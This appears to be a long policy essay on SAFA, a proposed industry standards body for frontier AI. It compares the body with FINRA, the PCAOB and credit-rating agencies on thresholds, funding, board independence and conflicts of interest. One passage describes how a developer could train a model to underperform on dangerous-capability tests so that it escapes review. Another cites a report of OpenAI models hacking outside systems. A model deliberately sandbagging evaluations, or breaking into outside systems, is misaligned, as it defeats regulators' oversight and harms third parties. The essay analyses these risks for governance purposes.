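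The regular updates in Hassabis's plan would keep the threshold current, but a model doesn't become safer when its rivals improve. If a frontier model can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, a startup's model with the same ability will be just as dangerous in 2028, but by then it may fall well below the threshold and be exempt. Google's later test avoids this problem because it depends on what the model can do, regardless of how many others can do the same. A body could reasonably use rising benchmarks to decide which companies are called Frontier Labs, but it should use a fixed test of dangerous abilities to decide which models need a review.

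If SAFA's members choose the benchmarks, they could set the threshold low enough to burden a competitor that is catching up, or high enough to free their own cheaper models from review. They could also skew the threshold unintentionally, since people tend to test for the risks they already study. An article in Tech Policy Press makes a broader version of this criticism of Google's paper, arguing that Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem" by separating frontier risks from familiar ones.

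A developer could also stay just below the threshold by training a model to do badly on the relevant questions, or by releasing a weaker version and improving it through later updates. Secret tests would make the first tactic harder. Pride and marketing also give developers reasons to seek high scores, but a company might willingly give up a few points on a biology test that its customers never look at. Securities firms didn't need such tactics to stay under the $1,000 limit, because the rule didn't count most of their trading. A developer could escape just as easily if the benchmark left out an important ability.

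### A developer that refuses

Consider an invented company, Tamarack, whose founders want nothing to do with a private regulator.

If Tamarack were a brokerage firm, it could apply to register with the SEC, but its registration would not take effect until it joined FINRA. If it took customers anyway, the SEC could ask a court to stop it, prosecutors could charge a wilful violation as a crime, and customers could try to cancel their trades. Tamarack could lawfully stay out of FINRA by trading only on an exchange of which it was a member, by keeping its business within one state and off the exchanges, or by persuading the SEC to grant an exemption. The first two options would be too restrictive for all but a few firms that want to serve the general public.

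Now suppose Tamarack develops AI, and its new model scores above the threshold. In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, the Standards Body might not know this before the release, because only Tamarack can run the benchmarks until then. Tamarack puts the model on sale on a Monday. The Standards Body buys access like any other customer, runs its tests, and declares Tamarack a Frontier Lab by the end of the week. It can then encourage Tamarack to adopt good practices and ask to see the next model in advance, but Tamarack can refuse again.

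In the second stage, selling the model without passing the assessment would be illegal, and Tamarack would be in much the same position as the unregistered broker. The Standards Body could still find out too late. A law could reduce that risk by combining two of the criteria. Any developer that used more than a certain amount of computation would have to report the model before release, and the model's benchmark results would then determine whether it needed a full assessment. This would miss some distilled models but catch most of the large ones.

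Under SAFA as the press has described it, Tamarack would risk little beyond bad publicity. SAFA could name the company publicly, and a bank or an insurer might then insist on an assessment before buying. Google could also refuse to host Tamarack's model on its cloud service, much as NASD's members withheld discounts from outsiders. But an act of Congress authorized NASD's members to do that, and without a similar act, Google's refusal might break antitrust law.

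A developer's refusal to join SAFA would also matter more than a broker's refusal to join FINRA, because a broker mainly endangers its own customers, while a dangerous model could harm people who have never used it. If nine out of ten developers joined, the public might still get much less than nine tenths of the protection that full membership would give.

### Meta, open-weight models and Chinese models

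Accounts of Meta's position differ. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing Business Insider and a senior White House official, gives a milder account. It reports that Trump telephoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August, and that Zuckerberg raised objections but didn't ask Trump to scrap the plan. He also argued that any appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach. Both accounts would fit with Zuckerberg preferring no regulator but wanting a mild one if it has to exist.

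Neither shows that Meta has refused to join SAFA. 李 connects Meta's expected absence from the first round to the vague definition of a frontier model. Meta has also signed the White House accord, so it has promised to hire an external auditor whatever happens with SAFA.

Many of the other developers outside the first round make open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Review before release is more important for these models because the developer can't correct or withdraw copies people have already downloaded, as a company selling access to a closed model could. It can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Users can also train away the safeguards.

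It is less clear who should have to submit an open-weight model: the original developer, a company that modifies the model, the site that hosts the files, or the business that uses it to serve customers. Securities law usually puts the duty on whoever deals with the customer. An AI law could do the same, which would at least give the regulator someone it can hold responsible when the developer is abroad.

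Often the developer is in China. According to Kahn, Kimi K3 almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic when it came out. American companies already use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he praised as fast and cheap. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model during a cyberattack because the safeguards on American models got in the way of its defence, according to a Fortune report linked in Kahn's column. If SAFA made its members' models more restrictive, some customers would probably switch to Chinese models for the same reason.

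A condition on selling in the US would cover foreign companies too. Kahn thinks that strict enough standards could become the global norm, much as many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about drugs. But the condition would not cover an American company that downloads a Chinese model from a server abroad and runs it internally, because nobody has sold anything. It also would not cover a model that a government builds for its own military.

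Finance has a partial solution for foreign firms. Under an SEC rule, a foreign broker can deal with large American investors without registering if a registered American firm handles the trades and takes on certain duties, an arrangement lawyers call chaperoning. An AI law could similarly make an American cloud company responsible for getting a foreign model assessed before offering it to customers. SAFA could ask its members to do this, but it couldn't require non-members to.

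### Whether the body would keep smaller rivals out

李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA would become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers, who might have trouble getting a say in its standards. Gomez makes the case at length in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. An assessment takes staff, documents and time, and costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one.
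2. The same cost is therefore a heavier burden on the small developer.
3. The largest developers will write the standards, and can choose ones that they already meet.
4. Customers will treat approval as a sign of safety, or a law will require it, so a developer that goes without will lose business.
5. The body will therefore protect the largest developers from competition, whether or not it makes AI safer.

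Hassabis replies that models below the frontier would be exempt. That answers the first two steps well for most startups and universities, which would have no assessment to pay for. Training a frontier model also usually costs so much that a review would add little to the total. The exemption helps a company that is just reaching the frontier less, because it would face all of the new costs at once, just as it became a serious competitor. Duties that increase gradually would be fairer than a single threshold.

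The exemption doesn't answer the third step, and it may make the fourth worse. Cohere sells to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, the kind of customers that might ask for a certificate. If SAFA assessed only frontier models, Cohere could be exempt and still lose a contract because it lacked approval. Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry prestige, which suggests that it would help to sell models. SAFA could let exempt developers volunteer for an assessment at a reduced price and give smaller companies a vote on the standards.

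Gomez cites a precedent from 1975, when the SEC chose three credit-rating agencies whose ratings would count under its capital rules, without publishing criteria for other agencies to meet. He points out that there were still only three 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He doesn't mention that the SEC recognised four more agencies in the meantime, all of which disappeared through mergers. Congress created a formal application process in 2006, and about ten agencies now qualify, but the original three still issue the great majority of ratings. Published criteria are clearly better than secret ones, but they may not increase competition much once customers are used to a few names.

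The precedent applies more to SAFA's plan to certify auditors than to its plan to assess models, because the rating agencies were outside evaluators whose customers needed their approval. Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, as do the three founders, but his argument is still a good reason to publish the benchmarks' thresholds and give excluded companies a way to challenge them.

### A handful of members

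FINRA has thousands of members, while SAFA might begin with three. Under the U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations*, the SEC may register an association only if its members are numerous and geographically widespread enough, and their business broad enough, for it to do its job. The law sets no minimum number, so three members might be enough if they built nearly all frontier models.

A small group of members can agree on a rule in one meeting, and everyone can see who is missing. The Authority can also know each company far better than FINRA can know a small brokerage firm, although fewer companies would share its costs.

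Most of the drawbacks arise because the members know and compete with one another. When FINRA brings a disciplinary case, two people from the industry usually sit on the panel with a professional hearing officer, and with thousands of firms it is fairly easy to find two people with no stake in the result. At SAFA, any panellist from another member would work for a direct competitor, so SAFA would need outsiders. Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain. FINRA can publish a warning about mistakes its examiners have found without revealing which firms made them. If SAFA described an incident at "a member", the other two would know it wasn't them and could probably guess which member it was.

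Each member would also have much more bargaining power than a FINRA member does. A broker that left FINRA would have to close its business, and its departure would barely affect the other members. If Anthropic left SAFA over a rule it disliked, SAFA would lose a third of its founders, while Anthropic could keep selling Claude.

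## Funding by the members

A company that left SAFA would presumably stop paying for it. A brokerage firm can't leave FINRA without closing, so FINRA has a dependable income and takes no money from taxpayers.

### What brokers pay

FINRA had operating revenue of $1,663 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Most of this revenue came from regulatory fees, which rise with the size of a firm's business. The table combines figures from that report with descriptions of the main fees from FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026).

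| Source of revenue | How FINRA calculates it | 2025 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gross income assessment** | Yearly, on the firm's revenue in the previous year, leaving out commodities; the rate depends on the revenue tier | $524.6 |
| **Personnel assessment** | Yearly, per registered person; larger firms pay less per head | $123.0 |
| **Trading activity fee and smaller regulatory fees** | Mostly a monthly charge on the firm's trades | about $493 |
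| **Rebates to members** | | −$150.0 |
| **User fees** | Per use, for services such as registration, qualification exams and arbitration | $386.5 |
| **Contract services** | Payments for work such as monitoring trading on behalf of stock exchanges | $285.6 |

The smallest firms pay little, with an annual minimum of $1,200, according to Barnes in *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*. Large firms also pay little relative to their revenue. InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* puts the firms' combined 2025 revenue at $776.8 billion, so the regulatory fees, after rebates, were about 13 cents per $100 of revenue.

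FINRA spent $1,716 million in 2025, about two thirds of it on pay and benefits. Its operating revenue fell short of its costs, but fines and investment income more than covered the gap, and FINRA finished the year with a surplus of $253 million. These figures include its subsidiaries, one of which runs a database of American share and options trades. Excluding the subsidiaries, FINRA budgeted $1,458 million of spending and $1,623 million of revenue for 2026.

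FINRA also has reserves of $2.3 billion, which came mainly from selling its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange between 2000 and 2006. The reserves would cover about 19 months of spending, and the board wants at least a year's worth. With more money than it needed, FINRA returned $50 million in fees to members for 2024 and $100 million for 2025. During 2025 it also cut its staff from about 4,200 to 3,700, partly through voluntary buyouts. A non-profit that has collected too much should probably give some back, but it is hard to know if a regulator with other sources of money would have chosen rebates and a smaller staff.

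FINRA keeps fines apart from the rest of its money. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists four permitted uses:

- one-off projects, such as new software, that improve FINRA's oversight or help firms comply;
- education for investors and firms, and training for FINRA's own staff;
- projects that a new legal, regulatory or audit requirement makes necessary;
- rebuilding the reserves if they fall too low.

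The board or its finance committee must approve each use of fine money. FINRA sets its operating budget as if it will collect no fines, and it doesn't consider fines when it sets pay. This removes most, but not all, of the temptation to fine firms for the money. In 2025 FINRA had $84.9 million of spending that qualified to be paid for with fines, $10.7 million more than it imposed in fines, and it covered the difference from reserves and surplus. Somewhat higher fines would therefore have reduced the amount it took from those funds.

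FINRA's board, which includes representatives of member firms and the public, approves every new or changed fee. A firm may object when FINRA files the fee with the SEC, but it can't refuse to pay. If a firm falls behind on its fees, FINRA's staff may send it a written notice and, 21 days later, suspend it or cancel its membership unless it has paid or asked for a hearing. A firm that withheld fees to protest against an examination would therefore risk its membership.

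### What SAFA might cost

Hassabis wanted "substantial" funding for his Standards Body but gave no figure, and nobody has published a budget or dues formula for SAFA.

The founders' earlier joint projects are a poor guide because they were so much smaller than FINRA, which spends $10 million in two or three days. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes the Forum as "industry-supported". In 2023 its four founding companies and several philanthropies pledged an initial $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for academic research on testing models for dangerous capabilities, according to Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund*.

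SAFA's costs would depend mostly on whether it tests models itself, which its planners hadn't decided in September. A few dozen people could probably write rules for incident reports and set qualifications for auditors. Testing would need engineers who could easily find work at the companies they were testing. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. FINRA has a milder version of this problem. It compares its pay with that of financial firms, but acknowledges it can't match the shares some of them give their staff. Its chief executive received $3.6 million in salary and incentive pay in 2026.

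Computing would be the other large expense. FINRA spent $141 million on cloud computing alone in 2025, and it doesn't have to run frontier models. SAFA's members could contribute partly in kind, by lending engineers or giving free access to models and computers. This would save a lot of money, but a company that disliked a test could then slow it down by providing less.

### An invented budget

The companies and figures in this example are fictional. A standards body has three members and a budget of $120 million a year. Alder earns $60 billion a year from AI, Birch $30 billion and Cedar $10 billion. The table shows each member's yearly payment in millions of dollars, first with all three as members and then after Alder leaves, if the other two keep the budget the same.

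| Member | Equal shares | Equal shares, without Alder | Shares by revenue | Shares by revenue, without Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder** | 40 | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| **Birch** | 40 | 60 | 36 | 90 |
| **Cedar** | 40 | 60 | 12 | 30 |

Equal shares are hard on Cedar, which pays 0.4% of its revenue while Alder pays less than 0.07%. If the members pay by revenue, each pays 0.12%, close to what brokers pay FINRA in regulatory fees. But the body then depends heavily on Alder. If Alder leaves, the other two have to pay two and a half times as much. If they refuse to pay more, the budget falls to $48 million, whereas under equal shares it would fall to $80 million. Cedar's departure would matter much less, since Alder and Birch could make up the difference by each paying about 11% more.

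Alder might get its way without leaving. Suppose the staff are about to adopt a test that Alder's next model will probably fail. They know that Alder provides 60% of the budget, and some of them may decide that the test needs another few months of work.

A real version would also have to define revenue. If a company's entire revenue counted, Google would probably pay most of SAFA's budget because of its advertising business. If only AI revenue counted, someone would have to decide how much of Google's search revenue comes from AI. FINRA handles a simpler version of this problem by leaving commodities revenue out of the assessment.

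FINRA doesn't name its largest payer in its accounts. If that firm pays 10% of the regulatory fees, it pays about $100 million a year. If the firm closed, FINRA could replace the money by charging everyone else about 11% more, or it could draw on its reserves for more than 20 years. It would lose less than $100 million, because most of the firm's customers would move to other brokers, who would then pay fees on the extra business. If Alder left the standards body, however, it would keep its customers and stop paying fees.

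If the three members of the invented body paid an extra $120 million into a reserve at the start, the reserve could replace Alder's contribution for three years under equal shares, or for 20 months under shares by revenue. The members could also sign contracts to pay for, say, five years even if they left. Courts can enforce such contracts without any new law on AI.

### Paying one's own examiner

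Nguyen and colleagues think the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators is the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis. Until about 1970, investors paid the rating agencies for their opinions. The agencies then began to charge the companies and banks selling the bonds. A bank with a new mortgage security could ask several agencies what rating they were likely to give, and hire the one with the most favourable answer. An agency that was too strict lost the fee. The federal commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

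The fees don't explain all of this. The agencies also used poor models, which underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. The same agencies, paid the same way, rated ordinary corporate bonds much better. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue such bonds, so no single company mattered much to an agency. A few banks put together most of the mortgage securities, and each could take a lot of business elsewhere. SAFA would be closer to the mortgage business, since its funding would come from only three members.

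Who chooses the examiner also matters. Brokers pay for FINRA, but they can't replace it with a more lenient regulator. Under the September White House accord, each AI company is to hire its own external auditor, and presumably could switch to another the next year. This is much closer to how the rating agencies worked. SAFA could make the arrangement safer by collecting the audit fees itself and assigning an auditor to each company. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would have chosen the agency for certain complex securities. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never put it into practice.

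The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a more encouraging precedent. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on the public companies themselves, roughly in proportion to their stock market value. Brokerage firms pay a smaller share. The SEC approves the budget and the fee each year. If a company hasn't paid, the PCAOB's rules forbid its auditor to sign a clean opinion on its accounts.

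The audit firms that the PCAOB inspects therefore provide little of its money, and they can't reduce its budget by complaining. The PCAOB seems willing to criticise them. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. Companies still pay their own auditors, so the old conflict of interest remains, but neither side can dismiss the inspector that now oversees the auditors. Congress can still abolish the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have done so and given its work to the SEC, and the PCAOB survived because the Senate dropped that part.

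SAFA has no power to impose fees. Congress could fund a later version through a fee like the PCAOB's, perhaps charged to the large businesses that buy access to frontier models. Like those who pay the PCAOB's fee, these businesses rely on the auditors' work. The developers would no longer control the budget, though they would probably still bear some of the cost by lowering their prices.

### Keeping industry money away from the standards

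Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting an AI regulator into three functions with separate structures and finances. One would write the safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Another would build the infrastructure, such as software for running tests. The third would evaluate the models. They want only non-industry money to pay for the specifications, so that "no dollar generated by an AI company" influences the standards those companies have to meet. Industry money would instead fund testing tools that every evaluator could use. It might go through MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its benchmarks of AI hardware.

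Brokers' fees pay the FINRA staff who write its rules, and FINRA relies on the SEC to reject any rule that favours the members too much. SAFA wouldn't have a supervisor who could do that, so it has more reason than FINRA to keep its members' money away from the people who write the standards.

But neutral funding is hard to find. Congress could provide it but could also withdraw it after an election or a dispute over a standard. Philanthropists are the other obvious source, but many of those who care about AI safety made their fortunes in technology. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. A strict reading of the rule might exclude him and anyone else whose wealth depends on the AI companies' success.

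The companies would also influence the specifications through their expertise. They know more about frontier models than almost anyone else, so whoever writes the standards will need to consult them. The tools they pay for could also give them some influence. For example, a specification might require evaluators to watch an AI agent work on its own for a week when the shared software can only run hour-long tests. Evaluators would then probably run the hour-long test until someone paid to improve the software.

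Even so, the proposal is probably worth adopting for the specifications, because they are the cheapest of the three functions. If they cost $10 million of the invented body's $120 million, a few foundations could pay for them without Alder's help. Replacing industry money for testing would be much harder. The foundations would have to find most of the other $110 million every year, and they would still need the companies' permission to test a model before its release.

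## Independence from the members

Money from outside the industry wouldn't make SAFA independent if its three founders also chose its board and supplied most of its staff. Economists say that an industry has captured its regulator when the regulator serves the firms in place of the public, which can happen without bribes or threats. A body can also be independent in some ways and not in others. FINRA's arrangements are mixed:

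| Question | FINRA's arrangement |
|---|---|
| **Who appoints the board?** | Member firms elect seven governors, and the board appoints the rest |
| **Who sits on it?** | Eleven public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive |
| **Who writes the rules?** | Staff draft them with advice from committees of brokers; the board approves them, and most go to the SEC |
| **Who decides cases?** | A hearing officer on FINRA's staff and, usually, two people from the industry |
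| **Where do staff come from and go next?** | Often brokerage firms, law firms and the SEC, in both directions |

### The governors

To ensure independence, the Securities Exchange Act requires only that at least one director represent investors and the companies that issue securities, and have no connection to a brokerage firm. FINRA's by-laws go much further by requiring more public governors than industry governors. In recent years, public governors have held 11 of the board's 22 seats, so they can still tie a vote if the chief executive sides with the industry governors.

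Small firms, with up to 150 registered people, elect three of the industry governors. Large firms, with 500 or more, also elect three, and the firms in between elect one. This gives small firms far more weight than they would have based on their share of the business. The board appoints the other three industry governors from particular parts of the industry, such as the brokerage arms of mutual fund companies. Governors serve three-year terms and may serve two in a row.

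The board also appoints the public governors, on the advice of its nominating committee, so people from the industry help choose the governors who are supposed to balance them. The by-laws say a public governor may not have a material business relationship with a broker, but this generally covers only the past year. Someone who retired from a brokerage firm two years ago can serve as a public governor. In 2017 an association of lawyers who represent investors complained that many public governors had close ties to finance. Industry governors can also lead the board. In 2024 the board chose Scott Curtis, an executive at the brokerage firm Raymond James, as its chair.

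Even a public governor with no such history may come to favor the industry. The job is part-time, and the governor depends on staff and on colleagues from brokerage firms to explain what a rule would do. Those colleagues know the details and can say what it would cost them, while the investors it would protect aren't at the meetings. A governor who wants a second term also has a reason to be agreeable.

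Research on company boards suggests that the power to appoint directors matters a good deal. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of a company's directors who had joined after its chief executive took office. Where that share was higher, the chief executive earned more and was less likely to lose the job after poor results. Formally independent directors made less difference if they had joined under the current chief executive.

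### The people who bring and decide cases

FINRA's enforcement staff can't file a disciplinary case until a separate office, which took no part in the investigation, approves it. A firm that loses before the hearing panel can appeal to a council on which at least half the members come from outside the industry.

FINRA's staff are harder to separate from the industry. Robert Cook, who became chief executive in 2016, had been a senior SEC official and a partner at a law firm that advises banks. FINRA bars its former officers from appearing in its disciplinary cases on anyone's behalf for a year after they leave, but they may join a brokerage firm immediately.

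This traffic could weaken enforcement or strengthen it. An examiner who hopes for a job at a bank might go easy on banks, or might try to impress them by being tough. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues tested both ideas in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), using the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 accounting cases. Overall, the prospect of a private job was associated with tougher enforcement, although some groups showed signs of leniency. These lawyers had thousands of possible employers, whereas a SAFA tester who wanted to keep working on frontier models would have perhaps half a dozen, and would have tested most of those companies' models.

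### The missing odd eighths

Much of FINRA's present structure goes back to a scandal in the 1990s. FINRA's predecessor, NASD, then owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. These dealers, called market makers, quoted a price at which they would buy each stock, the bid, and a higher price at which they would sell it, the ask. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors and a source of profit for dealers.

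Dealers quoted most prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. If they were competing freely, quotes ending in an odd number of eighths should have been common. William Christie of Vanderbilt University and Paul Schultz of Ohio State University examined the best quotes during 1991 for 100 of the most active Nasdaq stocks. In *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), they reported that odd eighths were almost absent for 70 of the stocks, including Apple. Quotes for 100 stocks of similar price and size on the New York and American stock exchanges used the full range of eighths.

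Without odd eighths, the spread can't be smaller than a quarter of a dollar. If the best bid for a stock is $40 and the best ask is $40.25, an investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $250. If one dealer lowered the ask to $40.125, the loss would be $125.

Christie and Schultz considered innocent explanations. Traders sometimes stick to round prices to speed up haggling, and dealers may want wider spreads on stocks that are risky or rarely traded. Neither explanation fitted the data. Christie and Schultz suspected tacit collusion, although quotes alone couldn't prove that the dealers had agreed on anything.

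Dozens of dealers could keep this up because each had little reason to offer a better price. Many brokers had standing arrangements to send their customers' orders to a particular dealer, who promised to match the best price on the market. A dealer who narrowed the spread would therefore win few new orders and earn less on the existing ones.

Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994, months before the article appeared in print. Christie and Schultz, now working with Jeffrey Harris, found that on 27 May the dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same thing happened to Apple on the next trading day. Economists working for the dealers still disputed that there had been collusion, but it is hard to see why the cost of haggling would have changed overnight.

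The Justice Department and the SEC opened investigations. NASD asked a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman to review its structure, and in 1995 the committee recommended separating the regulator from the market. NASD began separating them in early 1996, creating one subsidiary for regulation and another for Nasdaq.

The SEC published its own report in August 1996. Its investigators had recordings of telephone calls in which traders complained to colleagues who had narrowed a spread. The report found that NASD had seen evidence of the pricing convention years before the study and failed to investigate it properly. NASD had also been lax with dealers who reported trades late or refused to honour their own quotes. Meanwhile, as the dealers wanted, it had pursued day traders who used Nasdaq's system for small orders to profit from dealers' slow quotes. Local committees drawn from member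 firms decided whether to bring a disciplinary case and then judged it.

The SEC censured NASD, which agreed to:

- fill at least half the seats on its board and main committees with people from outside the industry;
- let its staff decide what to investigate and prosecute, without the members' involvement;
- have professional hearing officers preside over disciplinary cases;
- spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance, examinations and enforcement.

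Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. Because NASD sold its stake in Nasdaq, FINRA no longer profits from that market's success.

NASD knew the dealers' business intimately and could see every dealer's quotes, while the two professors worked from records that other researchers could also get. But NASD's members made money from the wide spreads and had a large say in what it investigated. The spreads could go uninvestigated without anyone ordering a cover-up, because the people with influence had other priorities.

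The case is weaker evidence that a better board would have solved the problem. Spreads first fell because of bad publicity, two years before the SEC's report. *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* (Barclay, Christie and colleagues, 1999) found that they fell again, by about 30%, after new SEC rules in 1997 made dealers display customers' orders that offered a better price than their own. The new structure also did not make the regulator reliable. FINRA and NASD received several warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, but failed to uncover his multibillion-dollar fraud before the SEC sued him in 2009.

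### Hassabis's board

Hassabis didn't say how many independent experts and how many open-source representatives would sit on the board of his Standards Body, who would appoint them, or what would make an expert independent.

The last question is harder in AI than in finance. Many of the best-qualified experts have worked for a frontier developer, and some were paid largely in shares. A one-year rule like FINRA's would do little about a former employee who left three years ago and still owns $5 million in OpenAI or Anthropic shares. A sensible rule would cover shares, research grants and consulting fees as well as jobs, though it would exclude many good candidates or make them give up a lot of money.

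The open-source seats resemble the seats FINRA keeps for small firms. Their holders would have reason to oppose rules that favoured closed models, but they would still be part of the industry. They might even come from large companies such as Meta and Nvidia, which have both released open models. No board member would mainly represent people a model might harm.

Under federal oversight, the government could appoint some of the directors. This would reduce the developers' control, but politicians have their own ties to the industry. According to The Straits Times, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife together gave it $25 million. Fixed terms for directors and a rule that no single official appoints a majority would help limit the influence of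 these ties.

### The people reported as candidates for SAFA

No account describes SAFA's board or how anyone would join or leave it. 李 reports that the founders' working group was discussing names for posts such as chief executive and chair, including Sriram Krishnan, Arati Prabhakar, Condoleezza Rice and David Friedberg. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano were possible science advisers. 李 adds that nobody had formally approached some of these people, and that some may already have dropped out of consideration. The table therefore lists people the group had in mind, whether or not they want the job.

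| Person | Background | Ties to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Sriram Krishnan** | White House adviser on AI policy under Trump | Former partner at the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI |
| **Arati Prabhakar** | Head of the White House science office under Biden | No obvious financial tie; helped to obtain the companies' voluntary safety commitments in 2023 |
| **Condoleezza Rice** | Secretary of state under George W. Bush | No obvious tie to a frontier developer; has been a director of C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses |
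| **David Friedberg** | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist | Early Google employee; Google's parent company invested in his holding company |
| **Beth Barnes** | Founder and chief executive of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models | Worked at OpenAI; METR needs developers' permission to test unreleased models |
| **Paul Christiano** | AI safety researcher and adviser to CAISI | On the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI; was a trustee of the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors |

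Krishnan is the only one reported to have been in contact with the companies about a post. According to 金融界, he worked at the White House from January 2025 to June 2026. *Sriram Krishnan’s next move fuels AI speculation* (Mullick, 2026) was already covering reports in mid-June that his next role would shape American AI policy. If he took the SAFA job, he would have gone in about two years from investing in technology companies to advising the government on AI, and then to running the companies' own standards body.

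The list is balanced between the two parties, and the candidates for the top posts probably have access to almost anyone in Washington. Barnes and Christiano know the most about testing models, and they also have some of the closest connections to the developers. It would be unfair to expect leniency from them on that basis, because both are known for taking the dangers of AI very seriously, and METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits. Still, Christiano could hardly help judge an OpenAI model while sitting on the board of the foundation that controls the company.

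The usual remedy is recusal, where the person stays out of decisions that affect the company. A recent British case shows its limits. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, when he accepted a job at Anthropic. Officials heard of his plans on 31 July and agreed in August that he could keep both posts if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. The job became public on 2 September. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, responded two days later in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She called the combination "a clear conflict of interest", since much of ARIA's research involves AI.

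Clifford resigned on 6 September. McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied to Onwurah that Clifford would stay until 6 November under tighter conditions. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the government every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. ARIA funds research in many fields, so its chair could step aside from the AI projects. But nearly every decision at SAFA would affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so someone who had to step aside from those decisions would have almost nothing left to do.

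### Whether outsiders can understand the models

Bill Gates and Nick Clegg criticised self-regulation in the days around the first reports of SAFA. Stan reports that Gates thought it was not enough for AI, and that Clegg challenged the laboratories' self-policing at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam. Neither is a natural opponent of the industry, since Gates co-founded Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Clegg used to run global affairs at Meta.

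One alternative is the Oversight Board that Meta set up while Clegg worked there, in which outsiders review the company's decisions about what people may post. Meta pays for the board through a trust, which makes it harder to cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. The board has overruled Meta many times on individual posts, and Meta has to comply. But its advice on general policy isn't binding. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025, the board could only complain afterwards that the company had acted hastily. SAFA's founders could copy the trust fairly easily, but giving outsiders the final say over the standards would matter more and be harder to do.

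The strongest reply to critics of self-regulation is that hardly anyone outside the industry understands frontier models well enough to regulate them. The developers have most of the experienced researchers, the computing power and the unreleased models. A board of outsiders might ban something harmless, or approve a test that a competent engineer would know was useless. It might also rely on the companies' own experts for everything, which would leave it with little real independence.

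Experts who don't work for the developers are scarce, but there are some. Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi, who helped write the CFR article on designing an AI regulator, came from government. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute also employ people who can test frontier models, though many of them used to work for the developers.

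People who know about a danger may also lack the freedom to act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some OpenAI employees evidently saw a problem coming. A SAFA staffed by people like them could be very useful, provided that their former bosses couldn't overrule them there too.

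SAFA could therefore hire heavily from the developers and still keep the developers out of its decisions. Industry engineers would help design tests and explain results. Directors without a financial stake in any developer would approve the standards, and the staff would choose what to investigate, as NASD's staff have since 1996. Testers would sell their shares in the developers on joining and agree to wait a year or two after leaving before working for a company they had tested. In return, SAFA would have to pay them very well, because two years is a long time to be away from frontier AI.

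## What an examiner can check before and after a release

SAFA's testers would have a different job from FINRA's examiners. FINRA mostly checks firms' conduct against rules published in advance, and it seldom reviews a product before it goes on sale. Hassabis wants his Standards Body to review frontier models before release, which is closer to what regulators of drugs and aircraft do.

### How FINRA examines a firm

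Larkfield is an invented brokerage firm with 40 brokers. A FINRA analyst monitors its financial reports, customer complaints and brokers' records all year. FINRA uses this kind of information to decide how often to examine each firm, from every year for the riskiest to every four years for the safest. Larkfield isn't due for an examination until 2028, but three retired customers complain that a broker talked them into swapping one annuity for another. A swap like this can cost the customer a penalty and earn the broker a new commission, so FINRA opens an examination at once.

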